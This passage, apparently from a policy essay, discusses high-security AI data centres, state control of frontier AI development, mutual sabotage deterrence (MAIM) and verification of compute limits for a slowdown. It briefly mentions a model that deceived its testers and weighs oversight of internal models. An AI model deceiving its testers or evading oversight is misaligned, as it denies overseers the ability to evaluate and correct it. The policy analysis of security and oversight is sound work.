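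Starting with pilots limits the risk of waste, because the government could test the technology and train staff before paying for the largest buildings. The pilots could also serve as emergency sites for models that turn out to be critical after training. In August 2026, such a site would have let OpenAI run Astra under better protection, although OpenAI could not have continued training it there.

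Nevo argues that developing these tools does not in itself slow AI progress, since nobody has to use them immediately. This is convincing for a new chip design or a feasibility study, but less so for the quarterly attacks, because companies would have to repair critical faults quickly and need engineers for that from the start.

The attacks would still be the most valuable part of the sprint. They would use unknown software flaws, break-ins, deception and employees' login details, so they could show whether a defence works against the attackers it is meant to stop. But a company would have good reason to be nervous about them, because the agencies would learn how to break into its systems, and an agency that relies on a secret flaw for spying may not want to disclose it. A developer in Anthropic's position, fighting the defence department in court, could reasonably demand a legal rule that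 testers use their findings only for repairs.

The SL5 data centres would also give the state more control over development. The government would own them and operate them through public-private partnerships, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. If companies could legally use their best models only there, a programme meant to help with security would let officials direct development by deciding which companies got space.

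### Secrecy, oversight and concentrated power

Developers use their best models internally for months before release, and AI Frontiers warns that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers during that time. Stricter security makes this harder to fix, because an outside researcher would need an escort in an SL5 building and could not take a copy of the model away to check results. If the work were also classified, an employee who told a journalist about a dangerous model could go to prison.

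Governments can reduce the conflict by deciding which information needs protection. A thief gains much from the weights or a plan of the network, but very little from learning that a model deceived its testers. AI Frontiers recommends that companies tell the government more about their internal models. It also suggests that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models before release with developers' consent, begin its evaluations earlier in development.

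Cleared inspectors could play the same role in a state project. But a government that ran the project and chose all the inspectors would be checking itself, so some of them should report to the legislature.

Merging companies into one project can make theft less likely but make it more likely that sabotage stops all development. To use invented figures, suppose three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their weights to thieves in a year, while a better-guarded central project has a 5 per cent chance. Merging them cuts the chance of at least one theft from 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³) to 5 per cent. If sabotage halts each developer's work with the same probabilities, merging raises the chance that all work is halted in the same year from 0.1 per cent (0.1³) to 5 per cent. A single project can therefore protect secrets better and still be a more tempting target for a state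 that wants to stop American development.

Separate developers also learn from each other's mistakes. Anthropic searched its own test records only in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and a single project would have no domestic competitor to prompt such a search.

Concentration of power is a more serious problem. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms on mass surveillance, and judges could examine how the government responded. The head of a state project could not easily refuse, and the public might never hear about the request. Elected officials have a better claim than company executives to decide how a country uses such power, but that claim is much weaker if the legislature and the courts cannot see what the officials are doing.

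### Sabotage as a deterrent

A declared race may also provoke other states. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) argues that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

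Hendrycks and colleagues want to use this danger to deter states from racing, a strategy they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state seemed close to dominating the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage its project. They could begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and escalate gradually to missile strikes on data centres, so that the target had several chances to stop. In theory, a state that expected this would not try to dominate the others.

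The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to argue that nuclear stability does not carry over to an AGI race. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than:

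V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disables the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of acting. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000, in any unit. A strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is justified if the prize is worth more than about 122. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100, so both sides have a strong reason to wait.

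In the model's AGI race, the winner dominates every rival and need not fear retaliation. The loser ends up with almost nothing and also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. Waiting is therefore no longer safe, and each side has a reason to move first. This result depends heavily on the assumption of total dominance. If dozens of nuclear warheads survived, as Delaney thinks possible, the winner would still have to fear retaliation.

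In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. One of their objections is that a state may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even an anonymous attack sets a project back, so the risk of one can deter a state.

Abecassis's essay for MIRI applies seven conditions for successful deterrence to MAIM and finds several problems:

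- Other states may not notice when a developer crosses the line. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the trigger, but companies automate their research gradually, and a foreign government would have to recognise the change from outside in time to act.
- The plan is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.
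- Sabotage may only cause delay. A developer can return to an earlier saved copy of its model, and the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither.

A delay may not deter a government that believes its survival is at stake. Attacks on targets beyond the AI project might deter it, but they would also bring the two states closer to war.

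Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. No country has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody has specified exactly what would trigger a military response. They expect recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to act. They also note that a state that hardened its project against attack would have less to spend on research. The point about spending is reasonable, but the power grid is a poor comparison, because a state would gain far less from a peacetime blackout than it might from superintelligence.

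Delaney estimates how likely the argument is to hold if the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months and, if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

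The estimates are personal judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the result to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten increases it to 39 per cent. His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could lead to a major war. Relying on deterrence with those odds would be dangerous. But rivals could attack an AI project whether or not any government adopts MAIM, so the debate also gives governments a reason not to announce a bid for dominance.

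### Would strong security help a slowdown?

If the leading states agreed to slow down, strong security would stop rivals from using the pause to catch up by stealing models. It would also keep dangerous weights away from criminals and from states that had not signed. A leading state whose models are easy to steal has less reason to accept such an agreement.

Each side also needs to know whether the other is keeping its promise. Spying provides some of that knowledge today, but an SL5 site would shut out many spies. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. Delaney advises people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race not to pursue SL5, so that rivals can see more and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. He also notes that China would have less reason to attack if it expected to catch up by stealing weights.

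Leaving models poorly guarded is a risky way to reassure a rival, because a weakness that lets a foreign agency watch a project may also let it steal the weights, and criminals may find the same weakness. Inspections could give the rival much of the information it needs without giving it the model.

For example, an agreement might ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of full speed, would need about 289 days to reach the limit. An inspector could work this out by counting the chips, without seeing any model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

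Counting chips would not reveal a secret site or a training run spread over several places. The limit on computing power would also have to fall over time. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed every eight months, a developer could get the same result with a quarter of the operations after 16 months. Limiting chip production, as Abecassis suggests, would leave fewer places to inspect but would also delay some benefits of advanced AI.

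A government that wants to keep the option of a slowdown should plan for inspections before it builds SL5 data centres. It could put power meters and chip-checking equipment in a room outside the enclave that holds the model weights. Adding these later might mean letting foreign inspectors into the most sensitive part of the building. Delaney recommends research on verification to both supporters and opponents of mutual sabotage, since either side may eventually want an agreement it can enforce.

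### Four tests for a new requirement

Whichever arrangement a government chooses, it should be able to answer four questions before it imposes a requirement on developers.

1. **Which attacker or dependency does it address?** A rule that favours domestic suppliers reduces dependence on foreign companies but may do nothing to stop a thief. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 did badly on this test, because it covered all foreign nationals.
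2. **What does it cost in capability?** The government should try the rule on one project first and measure the time, staff and computing power it takes. It should also count the researchers who leave or can no longer do their jobs.
3. **Who checks it?** The inspector needs access to the real systems and should not work for the organisation that runs them. For a state project, this means someone outside the department in charge.
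4. **How is it lifted?** The rule needs an expiry date or a condition that somebody can measure. A limit meant only to prevent theft might end when an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability.

A law requiring SL5 for every model able to automate AI research would pass the first test, because it would address top-priority operations by the strongest states. Its cost is still unknown. Only intelligence agencies could test the defences realistically, so the law would need to limit what they may do with their findings. Lawmakers could start with a pilot and let the full requirement expire after two years unless they voted to renew it.
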